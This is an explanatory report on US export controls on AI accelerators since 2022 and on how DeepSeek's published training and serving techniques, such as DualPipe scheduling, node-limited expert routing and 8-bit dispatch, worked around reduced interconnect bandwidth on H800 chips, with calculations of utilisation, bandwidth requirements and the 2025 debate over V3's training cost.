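# Whether algorithmic adaptation erodes export controls on chip interconnect and memory

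## What the controls restrict, and three ways engineering might weaken them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. These chips, also called accelerators or GPUs, carry out the arithmetic of large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. US officials justify the controls by saying that China's armed forces and security services could use advanced AI for weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

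The government has at different times measured chips by computing speed, by the speed of the links between chips, and by memory. Chinese developers responded with methods that need less of the restricted resource, and they published much of this work. The best known of these developers is DeepSeek, a subsidiary of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Some commentators concluded that clever software had made the controls pointless, while others read the same papers as evidence that the controls were hurting those developers. Judging between these views requires knowing what an accelerator needs to do useful work and which of those needs the law restricted.

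### What an accelerator needs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers first train the model by running it over trillions of tokens and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In the next stage, called serving or inference, the model answers users one token at a time. Both stages depend on four properties of the chip, but in very different proportions.

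Computing speed is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second (FLOP/s, for operations on decimal numbers). Training consists largely of multiplying big matrices, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, so computing speed sets a minimum training time. It also determines how fast a model processes a long prompt, because the model can handle the prompt's tokens in parallel.

Memory capacity is how much data fits in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. During training, this memory holds the parameters, the corrections to them and many intermediate results. During serving, it holds the parameters and the KV cache, which stores two sets of numbers, the keys and values, for every token so far. The model rereads them each time it produces a new token instead of computing them all again. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by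 DeepSeek's engineers, puts the cache of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, at 516 kilobytes per token. At that size, the cache for a 100,000-token text would take up about 52 of the 80 gigabytes on a standard H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can read its memory. It matters most when a model generates text. For each new token, the chip must read the parameters used for that token and the whole KV cache, but it does very little arithmetic with each number, so its arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting. A hypothetical chip that reads 3,000 GB per second and must read 60 GB for every token needs at least 20 milliseconds per token. It cannot exceed 50 tokens per second for one user, however fast its arithmetic. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users at once, so that each read of the parameters serves all of them,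 but the chip must still read a separate KV cache for each user.

This imbalance is growing with or without export controls. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that computing speed at 16-bit precision doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Engineers unaffected by the controls therefore also have good reason to economise on memory.

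Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which chips exchange data, over fast links inside a server (NVLink in Nvidia's systems) and slower ones between servers (often InfiniBand). The thousands of chips that train a large model have to combine their corrections to its parameters. If developers have split the model itself across chips, the chips also have to exchange intermediate results. When the links are slow, chips are idle while they wait for this data.

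The amount of traffic depends on the model's design. Many recent models reduce arithmetic with a mixture of experts (MoE). Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. An MoE model still needs enough memory to hold all its experts, since the next token may be routed to any of them. Developers therefore place the experts on different chips, an arrangement called expert parallelism. This increases traffic because tokens must travel over the interconnect to their experts and back, layer after layer.

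DeepSeek's engineers worked out what this means for serving. Suppose each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, and the message consists of about 7,000 numbers, at one byte each on the way out and two bytes each on the way back. Over a link of 50 GB per second (GB/s) the exchange takes:

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

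The model has 61 layers and alternates between two batches, so that one computes while the other communicates. The total is 2 × 61 × 121 microseconds, or 14.76 milliseconds per token, which allows at most 67 tokens per second. With links of 900 GB/s, as in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system of 72 chips, the same calculation gives 0.82 milliseconds and roughly 1,200 tokens per second. Both results are theoretical ceilings that assume computation never takes longer than communication. Under that assumption, output is proportional to link speed.

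### The rule of October 2022 and the chips Nvidia made to fit it

The first restriction came in August 2022, when, as the South China Morning Post reported, Washington barred Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to customers in China without a licence. A general rule followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, created a new category of controlled chip, numbered 3A090. A chip fell into it if it met both of these conditions:

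- a total transfer rate, counting both directions over all inputs and outputs, of 600 GB/s or more;
- a computing speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) multiplied by the bit length of the operation, of 4,800 or more.

A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, which puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Officials would start from a presumption of denial for most applications to sell such chips to China.

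The transfer rate excluded traffic between a chip and its volatile memory, which includes HBM, so neither memory bandwidth nor memory capacity counted towards the limit. The control covered only chips that met both the computing-speed and transfer-rate conditions, so a chip of any speed needed no licence under 3A090 as long as its links stayed below 600 GB/s.

Nvidia used that opening almost at once. The A100's links ran at 600 GB/s. By early November 2022, Chinese server makers were offering a version called the A800 with 400 GB/s links, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronews (2022). Nvidia said nobody could reprogram the chip to exceed the limit.

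The speed of this response surprised the officials who had written the rule. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, they had expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and had assumed that Nvidia would need several years to develop a chip that exceeded one threshold but stayed under the other. But Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts, and it blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links without reducing their processing power.

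The H800, the corresponding version of the H100, is a minor redesign. A source in China's chip industry told Reuters that it mainly cut the transfer rate between chips to about half that of the original (*Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*). Del Sozzo and colleagues add that the H800 is slower at 64-bit precision, which scientific simulation needs and AI training hardly uses.

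Customers with a great deal of money at stake found the slower links tolerable well before DeepSeek published its methods for coping with them in December 2024. CSIS cites reporting by The Information that the two chips performed almost as well as the originals, so hardly anyone wanted to smuggle the originals in bulk while the substitutes were legal. Nvidia's sales to China in the twelve months to the end of October 2023 exceeded $9 billion, although that total includes chips with little use in AI. This evidence is only a rough guide to the effect of the slower links, because it doesn't measure the loss of speed on a given task.

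### Why the rule of October 2023 dropped the test for links

Former officials told CSIS that by December 2022 the administration understood that the A800 and H800 defeated the purpose of the controls, but it did not act until October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips outside the first rule could provide nearly the same capability for training AI models as those inside it. A manufacturer could slow the links with little loss to the customer, so the link test let sellers avoid the controls and did little for regulators.

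The new rule judges a chip by two other quantities. Total processing performance (TPP) restates the old measure of computing speed with a clearer definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate steps, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 follows the industry's habit of counting such a step as two operations. Where a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, leaving out any that use an older, planar type of transistor. For chips that companies design or market for data centres, the thresholds are these:

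| Category | TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | licence |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | advance notice |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | advance notice |

After receiving advance notice, the government has 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead without a licence. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, fall outside the category if their TPP is below 4,800.

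The density test keeps manufacturers from evading the controls simply by selling many small chips in place of a few big ones. A manufacturer could split a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and 800 square millimetres of silicon into three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each, all far below the main threshold. But each would occupy about 267 square millimetres and have a density of 6.0, so it would still need a licence. To escape both categories, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 would have to occupy more than 500 square millimetres, and one with a TPP just under 2,400 would have to occupy more than 750. The rule therefore allows large chips that compute slowly for their size, however much memory they have and however fast their links are, and Nvidia later took advantage of this with the H20.

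One passage in the document is confusing. In a reply to a public comment, the Bureau of Industry and Security writes that it retains the transfer rate as a parameter of 3A090, but the revised text of 3A090 contains no such test. The Bureau's announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, confirms that the rule removes interconnect bandwidth as a criterion.

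On the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new requirement covered the A100, A800, H100 and H800, among other products. The rule was to take effect on 17 November, but the government told the company on 23 October that it applied to these chips immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Legal sales of the two substitute chips had lasted about a year. The chips already in China stayed there, so software that compensates for their slow links is valuable to anyone who owns an H800, but it does not affect whether a new chip needs a licence today.

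Later measures brought memory into the controls and changed which chips Nvidia could sell:

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM that suppliers sell separately from a processor |
| January 2025 | Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, with wider controls on chips |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 |
| May 2025 | Announcement that the government will rescind the Diffusion framework |
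| December 2025 | Approval of H200 sales to selected customers, with a 25% fee to the US government |
| 2026 | Further rules, and a tightening of chip supply in November |

### Three claims about adaptation

People who argue over DeepSeek tend to run three claims together, although each calls for its own kind of evidence.

One way is for software to offset a limit on bandwidth or memory. If developers rearrange the work so that chips seldom wait for one another, a chip with slow links can train a model almost as fast as the unrestricted version. Comparing the same job on both chips, or measuring how much of the H800's peak speed a real training run achieves, can settle whether this works. Even perfect software would not make one H800 do the work of more than one chip.

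A different claim is that the limits provoke efficiency gains that then spread worldwide, so the United States ends up helping its rivals learn. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom CSIS quotes, argued that Washington had inadvertently spurred Chinese innovation in this way. Del Sozzo and colleagues also think the restrictions create strong incentives to develop alternative technology. This claim is hard to test because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited H100s. Memory and interconnect are bottlenecks for unrestricted laboratories too, so an efficient method from China is weak evidence that scarcity produced it. Stronger evidence would be methods that help only on restricted hardware, or faster improvement in China than elsewhere.

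Defenders of the controls mostly argue that they still bind by limiting the total number of chips a company or country can use. Testing that argument requires counting chips, including those that smugglers bring in, those that Chinese firms such as Huawei make, and those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The elegance of a training method has little bearing on it. Someone can consistently believe that DeepSeek overcame the H800's slow links, that the controls pushed it to do so, and that China still has too few chips.

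### A simple model

A short formula shows how the claims fit together. It is illustrative, and every number in the example is invented.

useful output = A × u × N × c

A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. Utilisation, u, is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves in practice. N is the number of chips and c is the peak speed of each, so N × c is aggregate compute. Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of one unit, and runs them at 40% utilisation.

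| Situation | A | u | N | Useful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast links | 1 | 40% | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Slow links | 1 | 25% | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Slow links, adapted software | 1 | 38% | 10,000 | 3,800 |
| A tenth of the chips | 1 | 40% | 1,000 | 400 |
| A tenth of the chips, perfect utilisation | 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A tenth of the chips, better algorithms | 10 | 40% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
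| All the chips, the same better algorithms | 10 | 40% | 10,000 | 40,000 |

The slow link reduces this developer's output by three eighths, but good software brings it back up to 95% of its original level. A restriction that works only through u is fragile because the most it can take away is the gap between poor and good utilisation, and engineers are skilled at closing such gaps. If the developer instead lost nine tenths of its chips, it would have only a quarter of its former output even at 100% utilisation, which no real system reaches. Only a gain in A could make up the rest. If the developer published that gain, a rival that kept all its chips could adopt it too, and the ratio between them would return to ten to one.

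The formula simplifies how the hardware behaves. Its terms are not independent, since memory and links affect how much of c a workload can use. Some methods are also hard to assign to a single term. A mixture of experts raises A by reducing the arithmetic per token, but it adds traffic and may lower u. A smaller KV cache helps mainly by raising u, because it lets one chip serve more users. A published method also may not help both sides equally. A technique that hides the delay of a slow link helps a company less if its links are already fast, so publishing it narrows the gap a little.

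How much an algorithmic gain matters also depends on what the controls are for, which the ratio does not capture. CSIS cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that algorithms improve about threefold per year. At that pace a tenfold gain in A takes roughly two years, after which a developer with a tenth of the chips can do what its rival could do at the start. If Washington wants to preserve a lead, this need not be a concern, because the rival with more chips has also advanced in the meantime. If it wants to keep a particular capability out of Chinese hands, such as a model that helps to design weapons, the controls only delay that capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave both kinds of reason in its 2023 rule, citing China's goal of surpassing the United States militarily and the help that advanced models could give in designing weapons of mass destruction.

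## DeepSeek-V3: training over restricted links

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case of a developer using software to make up for slow links. DeepSeek released the model in December 2024 after training it on 2,048 H800s, whose NVLink bandwidth Nvidia had cut from 900 to 400 GB/s to comply with the October 2022 rule. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the methods DeepSeek's engineers used to cope with the slower links, and Zhao and colleagues added measurements and candid remarks about the hardware in 2025.

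Both bandwidth figures add the two directions together. An H800 can send at 200 GB/s while receiving at the same speed, though in practice the engineers got about 160. Each of the eight chips in a server has its own InfiniBand network card, which carries traffic between servers at 50 GB/s each way. Nvidia's modification did not affect these cards, and Zhao and colleagues say they chose eight per server to compensate for the slower NVLink.

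### Why communication took as long as computation

All but the first three of V3's 61 layers are mixture-of-experts layers. Each of these has 256 experts, of which the router picks eight for each token, plus one shared expert that every token uses. During training, DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers, four to a chip. Most of a token's experts were therefore on other servers. The 7,168 numbers that represent the token had to travel to those experts (the dispatch step), and the results had to come back (the combine step) before the token could enter the next layer. DeepSeek also had to send data along the same routes in reverse to compute the corrections to the parameters.

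DeepSeek's engineers found that this traffic took about as long as the computation, so a chip that did one and then the other would spend about half its time waiting. They scheduled other work during the wait and also reduced the amount of data sent.

### Filling the wait with other work

DeepSeek first ruled out tensor parallelism for training. In this common way of splitting a large model, several chips share each matrix multiplication. Each chip multiplies by its own slice of the matrix, and the chips then add up their partial results. This happens in every layer, and the next step cannot start until the sum is ready, so developers usually use the method only on chips joined by very fast links. Zhao and colleagues write that it was inefficient over the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth.

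Avoiding tensor parallelism because of the restricted links increased the memory each chip needed, since tensor parallelism lets each chip store only its slice of a layer. To free up space, DeepSeek's engineers recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them, kept others in 8-bit form, and moved a running average of the parameters to the server's ordinary memory.

DeepSeek relied on pipeline parallelism instead of tensor parallelism. Its engineers divided the model's layers among 16 groups of 128 chips and cut each batch of text into micro-batches, which move from group to group. The forward pass computes the model's predictions, and the backward pass then runs through the groups in reverse order to compute the corrections. Neighbouring groups exchange relatively little data, but the last group is idle until the first micro-batch reaches it, and the first group later has to wait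 for the backward pass to return. Engineers call these idle periods bubbles.

DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, addresses both the bubbles and the expert traffic. It pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another. It divides each pass into attention (where the model relates a token to earlier ones), dispatch, the experts' computation, and combine. It schedules these steps so that the chip computes for one micro-batch while the links carry data for the other. To keep such pairs available, DualPipe feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends.

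The V3 report gives formulas for the idle time. For an older schedule, known as 1F1B, and for DualPipe they are:

1F1B: (P − 1) × (F + B)

DualPipe: (P/2 − 1) × (FB + B − 3W)

P is the number of groups. F and B are the times for one forward and one full backward pass through a group's layers, W is the time for the part of the backward pass that computes corrections to the weights, and FB is the time for an overlapped pair. For illustration, suppose a forward pass needs one unit of computation and one of communication, so F = 2, and a backward pass needs two of each, so B = 4, with W = 1. An overlapped pair has three units of computation and three of communication, which run at the same time, so FB = 3. With 16 groups, the older schedule wastes 15 × 6 = 90 units and DualPipe wastes 7 × 4 = 28.

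DualPipe requires every chip to keep two copies of its share of the parameters. DeepSeek considered this tolerable because the experts, which hold most of the parameters, were already spread thinly across many chips. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) point out in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* that feeding the pipeline from both ends turned out to be unnecessary and that a later procedure removes it.

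### Sending less between servers

Overlap works only if communication takes no longer than the computation available to run alongside it. The two were nearly equal, which left no margin, so the engineers also reduced traffic, especially on InfiniBand, the slower network.

If a token's eight experts sit on eight different servers, the token has to cross InfiniBand eight times, but experts on the same server can share one copy. DeepSeek's software sends that copy over InfiniBand to one chip in the server, which forwards it over NVLink to the chips that hold the experts. On the way back, the server adds up its experts' results and returns only the sum. InfiniBand traffic therefore depends on how many servers a token is sent to, regardless of how many experts it uses.

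DeepSeek built a limit on that number into the model. The router scores every expert for each token. It then adds the two highest expert scores on each server, keeps the four servers with the highest totals, and chooses all eight experts from those four. If the router instead picked eight experts at random, they would lie on about 5.3 of the eight servers on average. Compared with that rough baseline, the limit cuts traffic by a quarter on average and by half in the worst case.

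Four servers may sound restrictive for a model with 256 experts per layer, but NVLink leaves room for several experts on each. The engineers compared the speeds of the two networks:

160 GB/s ÷ 50 GB/s = 3.2

NVLink can forward 3.2 copies of a token inside a server in the time InfiniBand takes to deliver one. A token can therefore use an average of 3.2 experts per server before forwarding becomes the slower step. Across four servers, that allows 12.8 experts, which DeepSeek rounds to 13. V3 uses only eight, so the engineers could have added five more experts per token without increasing communication time, though this would have required more computation.

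The same figures suggest that the cut to NVLink hardly affected this part of the work. When a token goes to eight experts on four servers, each server has an average of two experts that need a copy. InfiniBand, at 50 gigabytes per second, takes 20 milliseconds to deliver each gigabyte to a server, and NVLink, at 160 gigabytes per second, takes 12.5 milliseconds to forward two copies of it. InfiniBand was therefore the bottleneck even after the cut. The unmodified NVLink of an H100 would have forwarded the tokens sooner, but they would not have arrived from the other servers any faster.

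Finally, DeepSeek shrank the messages themselves by sending tokens to their experts in an 8-bit format instead of the usual 16-bit one, which halves the dispatch traffic. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, and a few very large numbers can reduce the precision of the rest. The engineers therefore gave every group of 128 numbers its own scaling factor, so that an outlier affects only its own group. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, 8-bit training changed the loss (the measure of prediction error) by less than 0.25% relative to 16-bit training. DeepSeek still sent the experts' results back in 16-bit form because it judged that this step needed the precision.

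Together these measures cut InfiniBand traffic in the forward pass by more than 60%, before any overlap. A simple system that sent a separate 16-bit copy to each of eight experts on other servers, and received eight 16-bit results, would move 8 × 7,168 × 4 bytes, or 229 kilobytes, per token in each layer. With at most four servers and three bytes per number, the figure is at most 4 × 7,168 × 3 bytes, or 86 kilobytes.

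### How well it worked

Zhao and colleagues report that the 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens per day and completed the main training run in less than two months. Since V3 needs about 250 billion operations per token, each chip performed about 385 trillion useful operations per second (TFLOP/s), or 38.9% of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. They also give a higher figure of 43.7%, which includes the half of each attention calculation that the model never uses.

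Both percentages are somewhat inflated because V3 did most of its matrix multiplication at 8 bits. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), a guide to running DeepSeek's models, lists the H800's peak as 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits. Measured against the 8-bit peak, V3's utilisation was only about 20%. Neither peak is quite a fair baseline, since the run mixed the two precisions.

The timings allow a rough estimate of how much overlap helped. One training step took 19.9 seconds, of which overlapped forward and backward passes took 14 and bubbles took another two. If communication had followed computation and each had taken equally long, the 14 seconds would have become 28 and the whole step about 34. Utilisation on the paper's higher measure would then have fallen from 44% to about 26%. On this estimate, overlap gave DeepSeek a large gain in u, in the simple model of output given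 earlier, without any new hardware.

The evidence suggests that once the schedule hid nearly all of the expert traffic, faster links would have removed little waiting time from the main part of each step. It does not show that the H800 matched the H100. Neither paper compares the same job on both chips, and with faster NVLink DeepSeek might have chosen a different design, perhaps with tensor parallelism.

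Much of this engineering would also have helped on unrestricted chips. Of the methods described here, Zhao and colleagues tie only the avoidance of tensor parallelism specifically to limited NVLink bandwidth. The others deal mainly with InfiniBand or with the gap in speed between InfiniBand and NVLink, which is wider on an H100 because its NVLink is faster. DeepSeek needed these methods partly because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model spread over many servers, and a developer training a similar model on H100s would have faced much the same traffic.

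No scheduling method can make up for missing chips. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but the company deployed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints", according to Zhao and colleagues. They do not name the constraints, but the American ban on further H800 sales is an obvious candidate.

### What DeepSeek paid for it

Adapting to the restricted links took up some of the chip's computing power. An H800 has 132 processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them, about 15%, for communication during training. These units passed data between the two networks, copied it in and out of buffers and added up the experts' results, while their matrix multiplication circuits sat unused. In the V3 report, the engineers complained about this and asked chip makers to build separate hardware for communication.

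Better software has since recovered most of the 15% loss, which suggests that the loss was due more to DeepSeek's early software than to a lasting limitation of the H800. The second version of *DeepEP* (Zhao, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's public library for expert traffic, cuts the number of units from 24 to between four and six for V3-style training, with equal or better performance. Nvidia's own library achieves a similar result, with about four units coming close to using the network cards' full bandwidth, according to *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel*.

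The effect of the restricted routing is harder to quantify. A router limited to four servers will sometimes have to pass over the expert it would otherwise have chosen. Zhao and colleagues list the routing among the techniques they tested for effects on accuracy, but they give a figure only for 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek dropped the limit in its next major model, V4, and redesigned how it splits the work so that training stayed efficient. This suggests the engineers saw the limit as a concession to the hardware, though they do not give their reason for removing it.

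The adaptation also took engineering labour. DeepSeek's staff wrote their own training framework, used customised low-level instructions for Nvidia's chips, and manually tuned the split of processing units between communication and computation. They also devised a logarithmic number format to shrink the results that experts send back. In tests on models of about 7 billion parameters, a 10-bit version did about as well as the usual 16-bit format. DeepSeek abandoned it because the chips were slow at converting numbers to and from the format, which could add 50% to 100% overhead to communication.

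### How much bandwidth is enough

V3 showed that one team could hide the communication of one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the paper accompanying DeepSeek's preview release of V4, derives a general condition for when this is possible. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, dates that release to 24 April 2026. The larger of the two V4 models, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token.

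Let C be the chip's peak computing speed and B the bandwidth of its links in one direction. Communication can disappear behind computation if it takes no longer, which means that

C ÷ B ≤ computation ÷ communication

where the right-hand side is the number of operations an expert performs for each byte that travels. Two dimensions of the model determine that number. The first, h, is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. The second, d, is the internal width of an expert.

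An expert in these models consists of three matrices, each with h × d entries. Multiplying a token by one of them takes h × d multiplications and about as many additions, or 2hd operations, so the three matrices together take 6hd. The token travels to the expert as h numbers of one byte each, and the result comes back as h numbers of two bytes each, which makes 3h bytes. The condition becomes:

C ÷ B ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d

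The length h cancels out because a longer token representation proportionally increases both the data to send and the arithmetic that covers the transfer. Only the expert's width, d, matters. In V4-Pro, d is 3,072, so the chip may perform up to 6,144 operations for each byte its links can carry. One GB/s of bandwidth is therefore enough for about 6.1 TFLOP/s of computing speed.

V3 has narrower experts (d = 2,048), so its limit is 4,096 operations per byte, or about 4.1 TFLOP/s for each GB/s. It needs 1.5 times as much bandwidth as V4-Pro on the same chip. V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, has the same expert width and limit as V3. A developer can reduce the need for bandwidth by choosing fewer, wider experts, although this may affect how well the model learns.

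Dividing the 8-bit peak speeds that LMSYS lists by these limits gives the bandwidth that two of Nvidia's chips for China would need:

| Chip | 8-bit peak | Needed for V3 | Needed for V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 483 GB/s | 322 GB/s |
| H20 | 296 TFLOP/s | 72 GB/s | 48 GB/s |

The cut to NVLink leaves the H800 with less bandwidth than V4-Pro requires, which is 322 GB/s. Within a server, the H800 can send at 200 GB/s, while an H100, which computes just as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, can send at 450. The difference matters less in practice because V4-Pro does not fit in one eight-chip server. Even at four bits each, its 1.6 trillion parameters would take up about 800 GB, and eight chips with 80 GB each hold only 640. Some of the traffic therefore has to cross InfiniBand, where both chips have 50 GB/s.

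The 483 GB/s in the table, far more than V3's links provided, assumes that the chip computes at its peak and that only the experts' own arithmetic covers the transfers. In training, V3 averaged no more than 432 TFLOP/s per chip even by the more generous count, which lowers the requirement to about 105 GB/s. Sending one copy per server instead of one per expert at least halves the InfiniBand traffic, which brings the figure to about 53 GB/s. DualPipe could also cover transfers with attention and with the backward pass, which involves more arithmetic than the forward pass. This is only a rough estimate, but it puts the requirement close to the 50 GB/s that DeepSeek had.

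In the H20's row, an ordinary 50 GB/s network card nearly or fully satisfies the condition, depending on the model, because the chip computes so slowly. Limiting chips' computing speed also reduces the bandwidth they need, so after the October 2023 rule a separate limit on links would have added little for models of this kind.

DeepSeek's engineers argue from the same condition that once a chip has enough bandwidth to reach the balance point, chip designers get diminishing returns from devoting more silicon to links.

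### The fused kernel

Meeting the condition makes full overlap possible, but the software still has to achieve it. A kernel is a program that runs on an accelerator's processing units. In a conventional system, one kernel sends the tokens out, others do the experts' multiplications, and another returns the results, with each waiting for the one before it. For V4, DeepSeek combined these steps in a single kernel that handles the experts in small groups, or waves. The chip starts computing on a wave as soon as its tokens arrive, while the links deliver tokens for the next wave and carry away the results of the previous one.

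The engineers compared this fused kernel with what they call strong unfused versions. It ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast on general inference workloads, and up to 1.96 times as fast on jobs where quick responses matter most, such as serving AI agents at high speed. They tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The Nvidia version is public in *DeepGEMM* (Zhao, Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's matrix multiplication library, which added it on 16 April 2026.

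These results show the benefit of better overlap on given hardware, not how a chip with slow links compares with one that has fast links. Overlap alone can give at most a twofold speedup, and only when communication and computation take equally long. DeepSeek's best figure is already close to that limit, and the engineers report that the fused kernel loads computation, memory and network so heavily at once that the chip's power limit starts to slow it down.

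### Where overlap stops helping

A training run has thousands of micro-batches, so the chip can nearly always process one while data for another is in transit. But when the model is answering a user, it cannot begin a token's next layer until the experts in the current layer have returned their outputs, and it cannot begin the next token until all the layers are done. The chip can work on other users' requests in the meantime, but this does not shorten the first user's wait.

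Zhao and colleagues calculated how much this delay limits V3's output speed. Over links of 50 GB/s, each of two batches of 32 tokens takes 121 microseconds per layer. The two batches together take 14.76 milliseconds to pass through all 61 layers, which limits output to 67 tokens per second for each user. At 900 GB/s the limit is about 1,200.

Both limits are theoretical, and DeepSeek had not tested the faster system. The calculation counts all 61 layers as expert layers, but the first three are not, so the slower limit is about 5% too strict. DeepSeek's actual service was much slower than the limit. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reproduces the company's figures for one day on H800 servers, when users received an average of 20 to 22 tokens per second. Part of the gap comes from long conversations, in which attention takes up most of the time.

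Overlapping communication with computation cannot help much here because the transfer takes much longer than the arithmetic. Under the same assumptions, an H800 running at peak speed would finish the experts' arithmetic for one layer and one batch in about 13 microseconds, while the transfer would take 121. The balance condition requires 483 GB/s, nearly ten times the links' 50 GB/s.

An operator can still give each user faster output by serving fewer users per chip. With 16 tokens per batch instead of 32, each transfer takes half as long and the limit doubles to about 135 tokens per second, but each chip serves half as many users. The links' total capacity stays at about 4,300 tokens per second per chip. V3 can also predict one additional token at each step and check it in the next. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of these predictions are right and that generation becomes 1.8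 times as fast. But the predicted tokens also have to cross the links, so when bandwidth is the bottleneck, the faster generation again means fewer users per chip.

The gap between 67 and 1,200 does not measure the effect of the export controls on the H800. The lower figure comes from InfiniBand, which DeepSeek used for all expert traffic when serving users, so the cut to NVLink does not affect it. The higher figure is for the GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 chips with links that carry 900 GB/s in each direction. The H100's links are about half as fast and connect only eight chips. By this measure, Chinese developers lack a large group of chips on fast links. They cannot legally buy the NVL72 without a licence because its chips far exceed the 2023 limit on computing speed.

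Measurements on real systems show a smaller but still substantial advantage. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* (2026) compared the 72-chip system with servers that join eight chips of the same generation. The test model, R1, is DeepSeek's reasoning model and has the same architecture as V3. The bigger system could spread the experts over 32 chips on fast links, while the smaller servers could manage only eight. The advantage grew with the speed that each user received, as SemiAnalysis' figures for output per chip show:

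| Speed for each user | Eight-chip servers | 72-chip system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 tokens per second | 2,423 tokens per second | 5,749 tokens per second | 2.4 |
| 120 tokens per second | 1,111 tokens per second | 3,988 tokens per second | 3.6 |

SemiAnalysis found the largest difference, a factor of 4.4, at 125 tokens per second. Operators with smaller groups of fast links can still offer quick answers, but at 120 tokens per second they need 3.6 times as many chips to serve the same number of users. A company that already cannot buy enough chips would struggle to compensate for slow links this way.

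## The 2025 dispute over what DeepSeek proved

Few people outside the field noticed the V3 report when DeepSeek published it in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and within a week its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store. According to CSIS, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek's claim in the V3 report that it had trained a model comparable to the leading American ones in 2.788 million H800 hours, for about $5.6 million. If that was all a leading model cost, American companies seemed to be buying far more chips than they needed, and keeping chips from China seemed to achieve very little.

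### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's engineers divide the total into three stages in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
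| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, but DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, and buying the machines costs far more. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, estimated in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that 50,000 chips of the H100's generation cost on the order of $1 billion. At roughly $20,000 each, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million, not including networks or buildings. The $5.6 million figure reasonably covers only the two months of hardware use that training took, but it would not have been enough to set up a laboratory and train V3.

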